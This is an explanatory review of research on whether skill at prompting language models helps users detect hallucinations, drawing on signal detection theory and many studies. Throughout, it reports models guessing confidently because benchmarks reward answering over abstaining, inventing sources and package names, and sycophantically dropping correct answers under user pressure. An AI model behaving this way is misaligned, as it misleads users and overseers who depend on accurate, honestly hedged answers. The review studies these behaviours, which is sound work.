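# Does skill at prompting a language model help users spot its hallucinations?

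## What prompting skill, detection and calibrated trust mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is accurate, but some statements sound plausible and are false or unsupported, such as an invented dissertation title or a birthday that is off by five months. Researchers call these hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the material in the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. If a user pastes in an article about a vaccine's approval and the model's summary reports a rejection, the error is intrinsic, and the user can catch it by rereading the article. Catching an extrinsic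 error takes outside knowledge or a search.

People who write good prompts tend to get better answers, but they are not necessarily better at noticing when an answer is wrong. Writing a prompt and judging the answer may require quite different knowledge.

### Where hallucinations come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be useful and, among other things, to make fewer errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to both stages.

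The obvious suspect is false text in the training data. It does contribute, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every training sentence were true. Their proof turns writing into a yes/no problem: is this text valid? Take a test set, half of it valid statements and half plausible errors picked at random. Count the model as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above a fixed threshold, and record how often that verdict is wrong. Then

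error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of how badly the model's probabilities are off at that threshold, usually small straight after pretraining. Put loosely, a model that cannot sort true statements from false ones will write false ones, and at about twice the rate.

Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns, which make the sorting easy. Birthdays are arbitrary. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and if the date never appeared in training, the data contains nothing to distinguish it from the wrong ones. The misclassification rate can then approach one half, and the bound puts the error rate close to one. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least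 about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Errors in these answers are hard for readers to notice. They are concentrated in obscure details, and they are as grammatical as the rest of the text because pretraining teaches grammar well.

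Post-training removes many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest survive because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and abstaining has none, so a developer who tunes for the score ends up with a model that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

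OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

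The team proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried an equivalent rule on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. The rule was in the prompt, so the result also suggests that telling a model to hold back when unsure helps but still leaves many confident errors for someone to catch.

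Cossio reports a proof that any computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues respond that a system never hallucinates if it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof assumes that each input has a single correct output and so does not allow for abstaining. But a system that abstains that often would be of little use, and the models people use try to answer far more questions.

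### How researchers score prompting skill

Prompting skill is the ability to write and revise instructions so that a model produces what the user needs. To measure it, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, gave participants a short writing test. Asking people to rate their own skill would have been easier, but the researchers thought such ratings might be inaccurate. They also did not want to use frequency of AI use as a stand-in.

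In the test, participants write one prompt asking an AI agent for a concrete three-year plan for Julie, a fictional client. Julie posts cooking videos to 1.2 million followers and wants to grow online and publish a cookbook within three years, but she works four days a week and has little time or money. Three language models then grade the prompt from 1 to 4, with 3 as the pass mark. A prompt that reads like a quick search query gets a 1, one that covers the gist loosely gets a 2, and one that captures essentially all of Julie's goals and constraints gets a 3. A 4 also requires deliberate craft, such as specifying an output format or telling the model to check its own work.

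One of the researchers scored 34 prompts by hand to check the machine graders. The panel of graders gave the same score as the researcher on 59% of the prompts and came within one point on 97%, and the panel's average had a correlation of 0.83 with the researcher's score. That is decent agreement for a screening test, but the 34 prompts came from an earlier version with a longer scenario, and a single human scorer is a weak standard.

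The test gives marks for coverage, structure and anticipating what the model will need. A writer can earn all of these without reading an answer or doubting one. The self-check instruction comes closest to checking an answer, but the model does the checking. The test also ends after one prompt, so it measures the writing part of the definition but not the revising part, in which a user would have to notice that something had gone wrong.

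The rest of the study can't fill that gap either. Participants solved Connect Four and Othello puzzles with an AI assistant, then similar puzzles without it, and the researchers looked at which ways of talking to the assistant were associated with better play later. They gave the assistant the best next move so that its advice would not vary in quality, which left participants few errors to find. Only people who passed the prompt test went on to play, so the study has no weak prompters to compare with the strong ones.

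### How researchers measure detection

Detection means correctly judging that a particular answer is false. General distrust of models isn't detection, because a user who rejects every answer rejects the good ones along with the hallucinations.

Psychologists have a standard tool for keeping these apart, signal detection theory, which they first applied to perceptual tasks such as judging whether a faint tone had sounded. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people whose job is to catch the errors of AI systems. For hallucinations, it starts from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of false answers that the user flags as false. The false-alarm rate F is the share of true answers that the user flags by mistake.

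Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the reasoning behind the next step. Suppose that every answer raises some amount of doubt in the reader, and that the reader flags it when the doubt passes a certain level, the criterion. False answers raise more doubt on average than true ones, but the two sets overlap: some falsehoods look fine and some truths look odd. Two things then decide how the reader performs, namely how far apart the two sets lie and where the reader puts the criterion. The formulas recover each from H and F:

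d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is sensitivity, or how well a person tells false answers from true ones, regardless of how readily they doubt answers in general. A d′ of zero means they cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is response bias, which is positive if the person tends to accept answers and negative if they tend to flag them.

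Suppose 10 of 100 answers are false, and a user flags 8 of the false answers and 9 of the 90 true ones. Then H is 0.80 and F is 0.10, so z(H) is about 0.84 and z(F) about −1.28. This gives d′ ≈ 2.12 and c ≈ 0.22, which means the user distinguishes false answers from true ones well but leans slightly towards accepting answers.

A second user flags four in five answers regardless of content, and so flags 8 of the 10 false answers and 72 of the 90 true ones. The hit rate is 0.80, the same as the first user's, but F is also 0.80, so d′ is zero, and c is about −0.84. Counting only the hallucinations caught would make the two users look equally skilled. Plain accuracy is also misleading, because the first user judges 89 of the 100 answers correctly (8 false and 81 true), while someone who accepts every answer unread judges 90 correctly.

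The distinction matters in practice because an intervention can change one quantity without changing the other. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Similarly, a general warning that chatbots make mistakes might lead users to flag more correct and incorrect statements alike, without helping them tell the two apart.

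If a user flags all 10 false answers, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers adjust extreme values. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. Here, that turns 10/10 into 10.5/11, or about 0.95. More seriously, d′ is free of bias only if doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for both true and false answers. Hallucinations could easily break that condition, since some are absurd and others differ from the truth by one digit. Yes/no judgements cannot test the condition, so researchers need to collect graded ratings. Without those ratings, a small difference in d′ between two groups that also differ in bias deserves some suspicion.

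### Why prompting and detection need separate measures

The number of false answers a user misses is the number received times the share not caught. Prompting affects how many are received, and detection affects the share not caught. In an invented example, a weaker prompter receives 10 false answers and catches 80% of them, missing 2. A better prompter doing the same work receives only 5. If this person also catches 80%, they miss 1, but if they catch only 40%, they miss 3, more than the weaker prompter. The better prompter must catch at least 60% to miss no more than the weaker one.

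A study that counts only the errors left in people's finished work cannot show whether prompting skill or judgement produced the result. A good prompter with poor judgement can end up with fewer or more errors than a poor prompter with good judgement, depending on how much they differ in each skill. Having participants judge the answers to their own prompts does not solve this, because strong prompters then face fewer errors and perhaps different ones. A study can separate the two skills cleanly by scoring prompting on one task and then showing everyone the same set of answers, some of which the researchers know to be false.

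### Calibration, trust and reliance

Confidence, unlike flagging, comes in degrees. A person is well calibrated if their confidence that answers are right matches how often the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues give the usual example, from the statistician A. P. Dawid, of a weather forecaster who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. A user who feels 90% sure of each of 20 answers is overconfident by 20 percentage points if 14 of them are right.

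Good calibration does not guarantee good detection. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 10 of them false, one user might be 95% sure of 80 answers, 76 of which are true, and 70% sure of the other 20, 14 of which are true. Another might be 90% sure of all 100. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first can tell which answers are more likely to be false, because the 20 they are less sure of include 6 of the 10 false ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes the same point about the models' own confidence, which can be perfectly calibrated even when sensitivity is zero. A course that teaches people that about one answer in ten is wrong could therefore correct their calibration without making them any better at finding the wrong answers.

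Trust is an attitude towards the model, while reliance is acting on what it says. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects well of the other party, and over-reliance as behaviour. In this report, over-reliance means acting on a model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means not acting on an answer when it is right. If the user in the worked example acts on every unflagged claim and no flagged ones, the 2 missed falsehoods are cases of over-reliance and the 9 needless flags are cases of under-reliance.

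Lee and See's 2004 model of trust in automation is the standard account of how trust, an attitude, relates to reliance, a behaviour. In this model, trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do; over-trust exceeds the machine's abilities and distrust falls short of them. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. A programmer with a deadline may paste in code that she half suspects, and a researcher who thinks highly of a chatbot may look up every reference from habit. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do with a false answer. Users also need sensitivity to tell bad answers from good ones, because a single overall level of trust can't separate them, however well it fits the model's average record.

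There are three competing answers to the title question. The first is that prompting skill helps users spot hallucinations, because people who learn to steer a model also learn where it tends to go wrong. The second is that prompting skill adds little, because detection depends on knowing the subject and checking the answer against sources other than the model. The third is that prompting skill makes detection worse, because people who are good at getting polished answers come to trust them too much.

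## The case that people who prompt well catch more errors

To revise a prompt, a user has to read the answer, compare it with what they wanted and find something wrong with it. People who do this every day get a lot of practice at finding faults in a model's work. They also learn where models tend to fail, for instance on exact dates, obscure names and page references. So a skilled user treats the first answer as a draft, while a weaker prompter accepts it. The skilled user asks for the reasons and sources behind the answer and checks these error-prone details most carefully.

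The argument is plausible, but most faults that lead to a revision are ones the user can see by reading the answer, such as the wrong tone or a missing section. A hallucination conflicts with the facts rather than with what the user had in mind, so a user who doesn't know the facts sees nothing to revise. The case therefore depends on whether the habits of good prompting also reveal false statements.

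### Prompting and judging as one fluency

Anthropic (2026), the company that develops Claude, studies its users with a framework that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, developed with the company. The framework divides fluency with AI into delegation, which is deciding what work to give the AI; description, which is telling it what you want; discernment, which is judging what it produces; and diligence, which is taking responsibility for how you use the result. Prompting falls mostly under description and detecting errors under discernment, so someone who writes excellent prompts but believes every answer is only partly fluent. But the framework counts both skills as parts of fluency by definition, and it takes data to show whether people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

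Some data comes from Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026. Its framework lists 24 behaviours, 11 of which can show up in a chat. The others, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen elsewhere. The researchers took 9,830 conversations with several exchanges from one week on Claude.ai, after screening out greetings, test messages and chit-chat. (The week was in January 2026 according to the main text, but January 2025 according to a footnote.) For each of the 11 behaviours, a separate classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4 marked whether each conversation showed it. The results changed little from day to day or across six languages, which suggests that the classifiers were consistent, though not that they were right.

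Users built on earlier exchanges to refine their work in 85.7% of the conversations, instead of accepting the first response. These conversations showed an average of 2.67 other fluency behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users in them were also 5.6 times more likely to question the model's reasoning and 4 times more likely to point out missing context.

The 5.6 figure fits the view well but does not prove it. Longer conversations give users more chances to question something, and Anthropic reports no adjustment for length. The company warns that the link is correlational and that a common cause, such as a harder task, could produce both behaviours. It also counted conversations rather than people, and the same person may question Claude closely in one chat and not at all in the next.

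More importantly, users can question answers without detecting errors. A user who writes "are you sure?" after every reply may still have a d′ of zero. The index doesn't record which replies were right, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

The index also contains a result that points the other way. In 12.3% of the conversations Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users behaved differently in these conversations:

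| What the user did | Difference from other conversations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Iterated | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave more direction and did less checking. Iteration also rose here while questioning fell, even though the two go together in the sample as a whole. If a single fluency produced both direction and checking, one would expect them to rise together.

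Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Polished work may look finished, so users see no need to question it. Accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface. Or users may check the work outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. This last possibility is a serious problem for the index, because the best checks compare an answer with something other than the model, and those checks tend to happen outside the chat. The index would count a user who looks up every reference without telling the model as someone who never checks facts.

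Survey evidence also supports a link, but only between students' ratings of their own AI literacy and of their own prompting. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks*, surveyed 234 students between July and September 2026. To measure AI literacy, they asked whether students felt able to solve practical problems with AI, judge whether an application suits a task and tell technical concepts apart. Students who rated their literacy one standard deviation higher also rated their prompting 0.39 standard deviations higher, with attitudes, intentions and ethical views held constant. Of the 14 associations tested, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of it may come from people who tend to agree with any flattering statement about themselves.

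In the same survey, 70.5% of students said they could change a prompt to help correct factual errors or bias. They would have to notice the problem first, and Fan and Liu did not test whether students could do that. About 30 students described their difficulties with prompting, of whom about 12 mentioned conveying their meaning to the model and about four mentioned checking facts. This group is small and self-selected, but its answers fit the worry that users revise prompts mainly when an answer doesn't match what they meant to ask for.

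### Prompting moves that expose errors

Skilled users can test an answer in several ways from within the chat. The most obvious is to ask for a source, which lets them look up a claim they cannot judge themselves. They still have to check the source, because a model can invent that too. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, give two examples from a test of impossible programming requests. One model, gpt-oss 120B, backed a false claim about Intel processors with an invented quotation from Intel's manual. Another, MiniMax-M3, attributed a non-existent software package to Microsoft, which the researchers say removes the reader's reason to check. Neither prompt had asked for sources, so a model may supply false support even when nobody requests it.

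Asking the same question again can expose a guess, as it did with DeepSeek-V3 and Kalai's birthday. It helps to ask in a fresh session, because in the old one the model continues from text that includes its first answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models elaborated on an initial mistake with further false explanations. The old session also contains the user's own remarks, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that such context often makes models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

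Asking a model the same question again may not expose a hallucination, because the model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied recommendations of agent skills, which are small bundles of instructions that developers download from public registries to teach an AI agent one task. They put 500 requests to seven systems ten times each and looked at the false name that each system gave most often for a request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name 7.8 times out of ten on average, and all ten times in 53% of cases. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave theirs only 1.5 to 2 times. Asking again would therefore expose many of the open-weight models' false names but few of Claude's.

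A model can also repeat an error on a question it is able to answer correctly. For each of three small open models, Simhi and colleagues found trivia questions that the model could answer reliably when asked directly. They then put the questions in other prompts with the same meaning, and the models got some of them wrong while assigning high certainty to the wrong answers. These confident errors appeared in 9% to 43% of cases and recurred across prompts more consistently than other hallucinations did, so rewording a question is an unreliable way to catch them.

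Asking a different model works better, but it also rejects many correct answers. When Yuan and colleagues kept only the skill names that at least two models had produced, they removed 92.8% of the distinct false names but also 55.2% of the real ones. In signal-detection terms, that is a d′ of about 1.3 with a strong bias towards rejection. Models also invent some of the same names. Six independently produced "classification-model-builder", and because shared false names recur, they made up 15.3% of all the false recommendations in the study.

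A user can ask the first model to criticise its own answer instead of consulting a second one. Kalai and colleagues' bound gives some theoretical support for this. It implies that a newly pretrained model is better at telling true statements from false ones than at writing true ones, so having it check its answer might catch some errors. But for arbitrary facts its judgments can be little better than chance, and the names of agent skills are about as arbitrary as birthdays.

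Yuan and colleagues asked seven models whether particular skills existed, and the models answered "no" to nearly everything. They rejected 91% of the false names they had produced themselves, but also 90% of the real ones, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.06). Anyone who tested the check only on false names would have thought it excellent. In a separate test, the team told four open-weight models to review their recommendations and delete any name they could not verify. The share of false names fell from 40.8% to 33.2%, mostly because the share of requests with no recommendation rose from 73.9% to 87.4%.

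Self-criticism may work better when the model's output already shows doubt. In 19% of the fabrications that Dasu and colleagues collected, the model's output included a warning that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, followed by the code anyway. The figure was 29% for the three models that fabricated least. The researchers suggest asking whether a task is feasible before asking for the code, which is sensible, although they did not test it. This would help less with the 66% of fabrications that came with no caveat.

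### What happens when users challenge an answer

A user can also argue against a model's answer. Ideally, a model with good grounds for its answer would hold firm and one that guessed would give way, so its reaction would help the user judge the answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of 2024 on mathematical and medical questions, using four kinds of objection that ranged from a plain one to one backed by citations. The models changed their answers in 58.19% of all the replies analysed. The change led to a right answer in 43.52% of all replies and to a wrong one in 14.66%.

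About three in four changes were therefore improvements. But the researchers knew the right answers and argued for them when a model was wrong. A user who only suspects an error cannot do that. If the user pushes back and the model changes its answer, the user does not know whether the change was an improvement.

The form of the challenge also matters. Fanous and colleagues found that simple objections most often led models to switch to a right answer, while rebuttals with citations most often led them to switch to a wrong one. A brief "I don't think that's right" is therefore a safer test than the counterargument with references that a more sophisticated user might write. Asking a third or fourth time adds little, since the behaviour persisted through further rebuttals 78.5% of the time.

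*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on three small open models. The finished models gave up correct answers 42.6%, 45.7% and 67.9% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the 14.66% in *SycEval*, which is a share of all replies, including those that were wrong from the start. Earlier versions of the models, which had only been through pretraining, gave up correct answers 59% to 78.4% of the time, so giving way is not just a by-product of later training on what people prefer.

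Larger and newer models are still sycophantic. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between a simulated user and eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The simulated user insisted, cited personal experience or steered towards a preferred answer. The models showed some form of sycophancy, which here includes undeserved praise, in 26.2% to 64.4% of the 390 conversations designed to provoke it. On average, they dropped a well-supported position under pressure alone in 33% of the conversations. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so everyday rates are probably lower. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, which is another reason to ask again in a fresh session instead of arguing.

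Sycophancy is also where prompting helps most clearly. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the models a standing instruction to put accuracy first, GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. With or without the instruction, the judge found no case in which a model refused to change its position after the user supplied good new evidence. But with the instruction, the models more often ignored or dismissed what users said about their feelings. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) similarly reports that giving the model a third-person persona improved its score for holding a position in debates by up to 63.8%.

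A user who gives such an instruction at the start should learn more from challenging an answer later, because the model is less likely to change its answer just to agree with them. Few users seem to do this. Anthropic found that people told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30% of conversations. And a model that keeps its answer when challenged may still be wrong, particularly if it makes the same error every time.

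### How far prompting changes the error rate

Good prompting might also protect users by leaving fewer errors to catch. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others for help with a software package that nobody had published. The models fabricated an answer 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Requests that sounded like routine work, such as an example for a company's internal documentation, drew fabrications 64% of the time, compared with 43% for the same sort of request from someone who said they were learning the language. The 21-point gap is large but uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points. Each request also appeared in only one wording, so the comparison is between different requests.

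A clear, complete prompt can still belong to the riskier group. The wording also mattered less than whether the thing requested existed. Models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, but they accepted plausible, correctly spelled names of fictional packages in 94% of requests for JavaScript packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, accepted all 22 fictional JavaScript and Rust packages. To avoid these fabrications, the user would have had to know or find out that the package did not exist.

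Language models can recommend names that don't exist even when told to verify them. In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues included a caution against unverified names in all 15,000 requests. Requests taken from developer forums told the model to search if it was unsure and to leave the list of names empty if it could not verify one. Requests built from descriptions of real skills told it not to guess. Even so, 49.4% of the distinct names recommended by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51.4% of those recommended by GLM-4.5-Air did not exist, although both models could search the web. Across all 12 systems, the figure ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, but it recommended nothing for 52.5% of the requests.

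The searches failed because the models, when told to verify, checked the wrong thing. A model that looks up "file-system-operations" finds plenty of pages, because the phrase means something, but none of them shows that a skill of that name exists. The study had no group of requests without a caution, so it is unclear how much the instruction to verify helped. Giving four open-weight models a list of ten real names to choose from worked far better, reducing the share of false names from 40.8% to 3.2%. Even then, the best-defended system named the right skill only about one time in six.

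Those experiments tested prompts that researchers had written. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues studied what people do after training. In April 2024 they gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour workshop on prompting. Before and after the workshop, each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the abstract of a medical article into a short social media post, with a different article each time. Four academics then counted the mistakes in each post without knowing whether it was written before or after the workshop.

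The share of journalists who supplied context in their prompts rose from 41% to 69%, and their average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale. Their accuracy did not clearly improve. Factual errors fell from 0.76 to 0.54 per post for an article on psychiatric hospitalisation but rose from 0.36 to 0.48 for one on gun violence, and neither change was statistically significant. With 29 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect; the team estimates it would have needed 222. It also counted only the errors left in finished posts, so it cannot separate the effect of prompting from that of judgement.

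After the workshop, the journalists' rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness also fell from 4.93 to 4.76, again not a significant change, and some called its output "not trustable". Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that working more closely with the model had made its limits clearer, which is what good prompters are supposed to learn. But people can think less of ChatGPT in general without spotting more of its errors, and only studies that measure prompting and detection in the same people can show whether the two improve together.

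## The case that spotting errors depends on subject knowledge and checking

A false answer can fit a good prompt perfectly, so to find the error, users need to either know the subject already or check the claim against something other than the model, such as a textbook, a database or the result of running any code the model wrote.

On this view, prompting skill adds little to detection because it supplies neither subject knowledge nor a check on the answer. Asking the model again is a poor substitute for either, since it may repeat the same error. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, put 20 multiple-choice questions on basic mechanics to GPT-5.1 a hundred times each. On two of them, the model chose the same wrong option every time.

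Knowledge and checking can make up for each other. Let k be the share of false answers that a user recognises from knowledge alone, v the share of the rest that the user checks, and s the share of those checks that expose the error. The share of false answers caught is then

k + (1 − k) × v × s

A hypothetical expert who recognises 60% of false answers on sight, but checks only 10% of the rest with checks that work 90% of the time, would catch about 64%. A novice who recognises only 10%, but checks 80% of the rest with checks that work 80% of the time, would catch about 68%. This calculation doesn't include prompting skill directly, but that skill might somewhat raise how often users check and how often their checks work, since a user who asks for exact page references can check them faster.

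Subject knowledge also makes it harder to test whether prompting skill helps users spot hallucinations. A nurse who asks about drug interactions will probably write a better prompt than a layperson, because she knows which details matter, and she will probably notice more errors in the answer for the same reason. The two skills would then be correlated even if neither helped the other. A convincing test has to measure both in the same people and control for their subject knowledge.

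### Prompting and judging in the same people

Two studies of French schoolchildren come close to such a test. In the first, *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 used ChatGPT 3.5 to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, either precise or vague. The pupils said whether the suggestion was a good one, then used it or wrote their own, and rated the usefulness of every answer on a three-point scale. The researchers rated the same answers for whether they gave a real explanation or only general, isolated information.

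The pupils did badly at telling good prompts from poor ones (average d′ = 0.19) and good answers from poor ones (average d′ = 0.07). Neither average differed reliably from zero. The pupils accepted 75.9% of the good answers and 71.4% of the poor ones.

These averages don't settle whether prompting skill helps users spot hallucinations, because pupils varied a lot (the standard deviations were 0.8 and 1.2), and those who judged prompts best may or may not have also judged answers best. Abdelghani and colleagues do not report the correlation between the two scores. It would have been hard to detect anyway, since each pupil judged only six prompts and about six answers, and chance strongly affects scores from so few trials.

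Pupils with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at judging both prompts and answers, so the two skills may share a cause. Pupils who rated themselves as better at planning and monitoring their own thinking were better at judging prompts (r = 0.30), but the researchers report no such link for judging answers.

The test of answers also does not show whether pupils can spot hallucinations. The poor answers were vague, and a pupil can notice vagueness by comparing the answer with the question, without knowing whether anything in it is true. The scoring may also have understated the pupils' ability. The researchers counted the middle rating, which described an answer as general or incomplete, as acceptance, so a pupil who correctly recognised a vague answer as incomplete is counted in the 71.4%.

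Judging prompts is also different from writing them. Pupils got a good answer from 38.9% of their own prompts, compared with 84.4% of the precise suggestions and 31.1% of the vague ones. When they judged a suggestion to be poor, they still used it in 75.9% of cases.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Every pupil saw three prompts that contained the necessary details and three that left some out.

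The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. But they also accepted slightly fewer of the complete ones, and they were not reliably better at telling the two apart (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28, p = 0.15). Their judgement of answers improved more clearly. Pupils in both groups judged answers more accurately when the prompt was complete, and this effect was larger after the workshop (odds ratio of 2.52, p = 0.012).

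If a single skill lay behind both tasks, we would expect the workshop to improve both. One significant result and one non-significant result do not establish that the skills are separate, because the difference between the two results may not itself be significant. The two analyses also used different methods, and the second left out every case in which a pupil had rejected the suggested prompt. The workshop taught prompting and evaluation together, so the results cannot show whether better prompting alone would improve judgement. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start.

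Pupils who were better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones wrote better final answers, by about 1.8 points out of 20 for each unit of d′. Part of that link is expected, because pupils who pick better prompts get better material to work with. Clerc and colleagues do not report whether these pupils were also better at judging the model's answers. They also deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources, one of the two things that detection depends on in this view.

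Neither study directly answers the title question, and neither tested what the pupils knew about the subject. Evidence that a prompting score still predicted d′ among people with equal subject knowledge would count against this view, while finding that the link disappeared would support it.

### What tests of AI skill measure

Researchers often measure something broader than prompting or detection and use it as a stand-in for both. Li and colleagues, for instance, treat their prompt-writing test as a proxy for a person's literacy in interacting with AI. That is reasonable if people who are good at one part of literacy tend to be good at the others, but the research on measurement gives little reason to assume so.

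Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed 24 publications on measures of competent AI use and sorted what they measure into four areas. The first is knowing about AI and using it, where prompting would mostly fall. The second is judging an AI's claims, which includes checking their sources and whether anything supports them. The other two are deciding how far to rely on AI and controlling AI agents that can take actions. Verí warns against treating these areas as one scale, because a person may know a lot about AI and still rely on it badly. However, this is one reviewer's classification, and it does not show how strongly skill in one area correlates with skill in another.

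Verí's main statistical result concerns a different gap, between how AI-literate people think they are and how they score on a test. Across three studies with 2,765 participants, self-ratings and test scores had a correlation of 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). A correlation that size would mean self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. Unreliable tests probably don't explain the weak correlation, because in two of the studies the same tests had correlations of 0.58 and 0.59 with another test of AI knowledge.

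The evidence behind this figure is narrow, because all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same questionnaire. The largest, which has about 77% of the weight, reports a correlation of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.11, but with 2,131 people the p-value should be about 0.02. A separate study of 288 teachers found somewhat higher correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24, between parts of a questionnaire and a test. Even these are far too low for self-ratings to replace a test. The survey by Fan and Liu, in which students who rated their AI literacy higher also rated their prompting higher, is therefore weak evidence of how well those students prompt and weaker evidence of whether they catch errors.

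A knowledge test is better than a self-rating but still does not measure how well people spot hallucinations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can know that models hallucinate and still miss a hallucination in their own work when time is short. The paper proposes testing people on realistic work with a live AI assistant.

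Such a test has an obvious weakness: a candidate can paste the question into the assistant and hand in whatever comes back. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of this strategy the item's AI floor, c. If F(θ) is the probability that a person of ability θ can do the human part of the task, the probability of passing is

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) × F(θ)

and the floor multiplies the amount the item reveals about the person by 1 − c/P(θ). Suppose the assistant alone passes 60% of the time and the candidate has an even chance of doing the human part. Then P is 0.8, and the item reveals only a quarter of what it would with a floor of zero.

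Current models answer most ordinary questions correctly, so researchers studying detection have to seek out enough questions that the model itself answers incorrectly.

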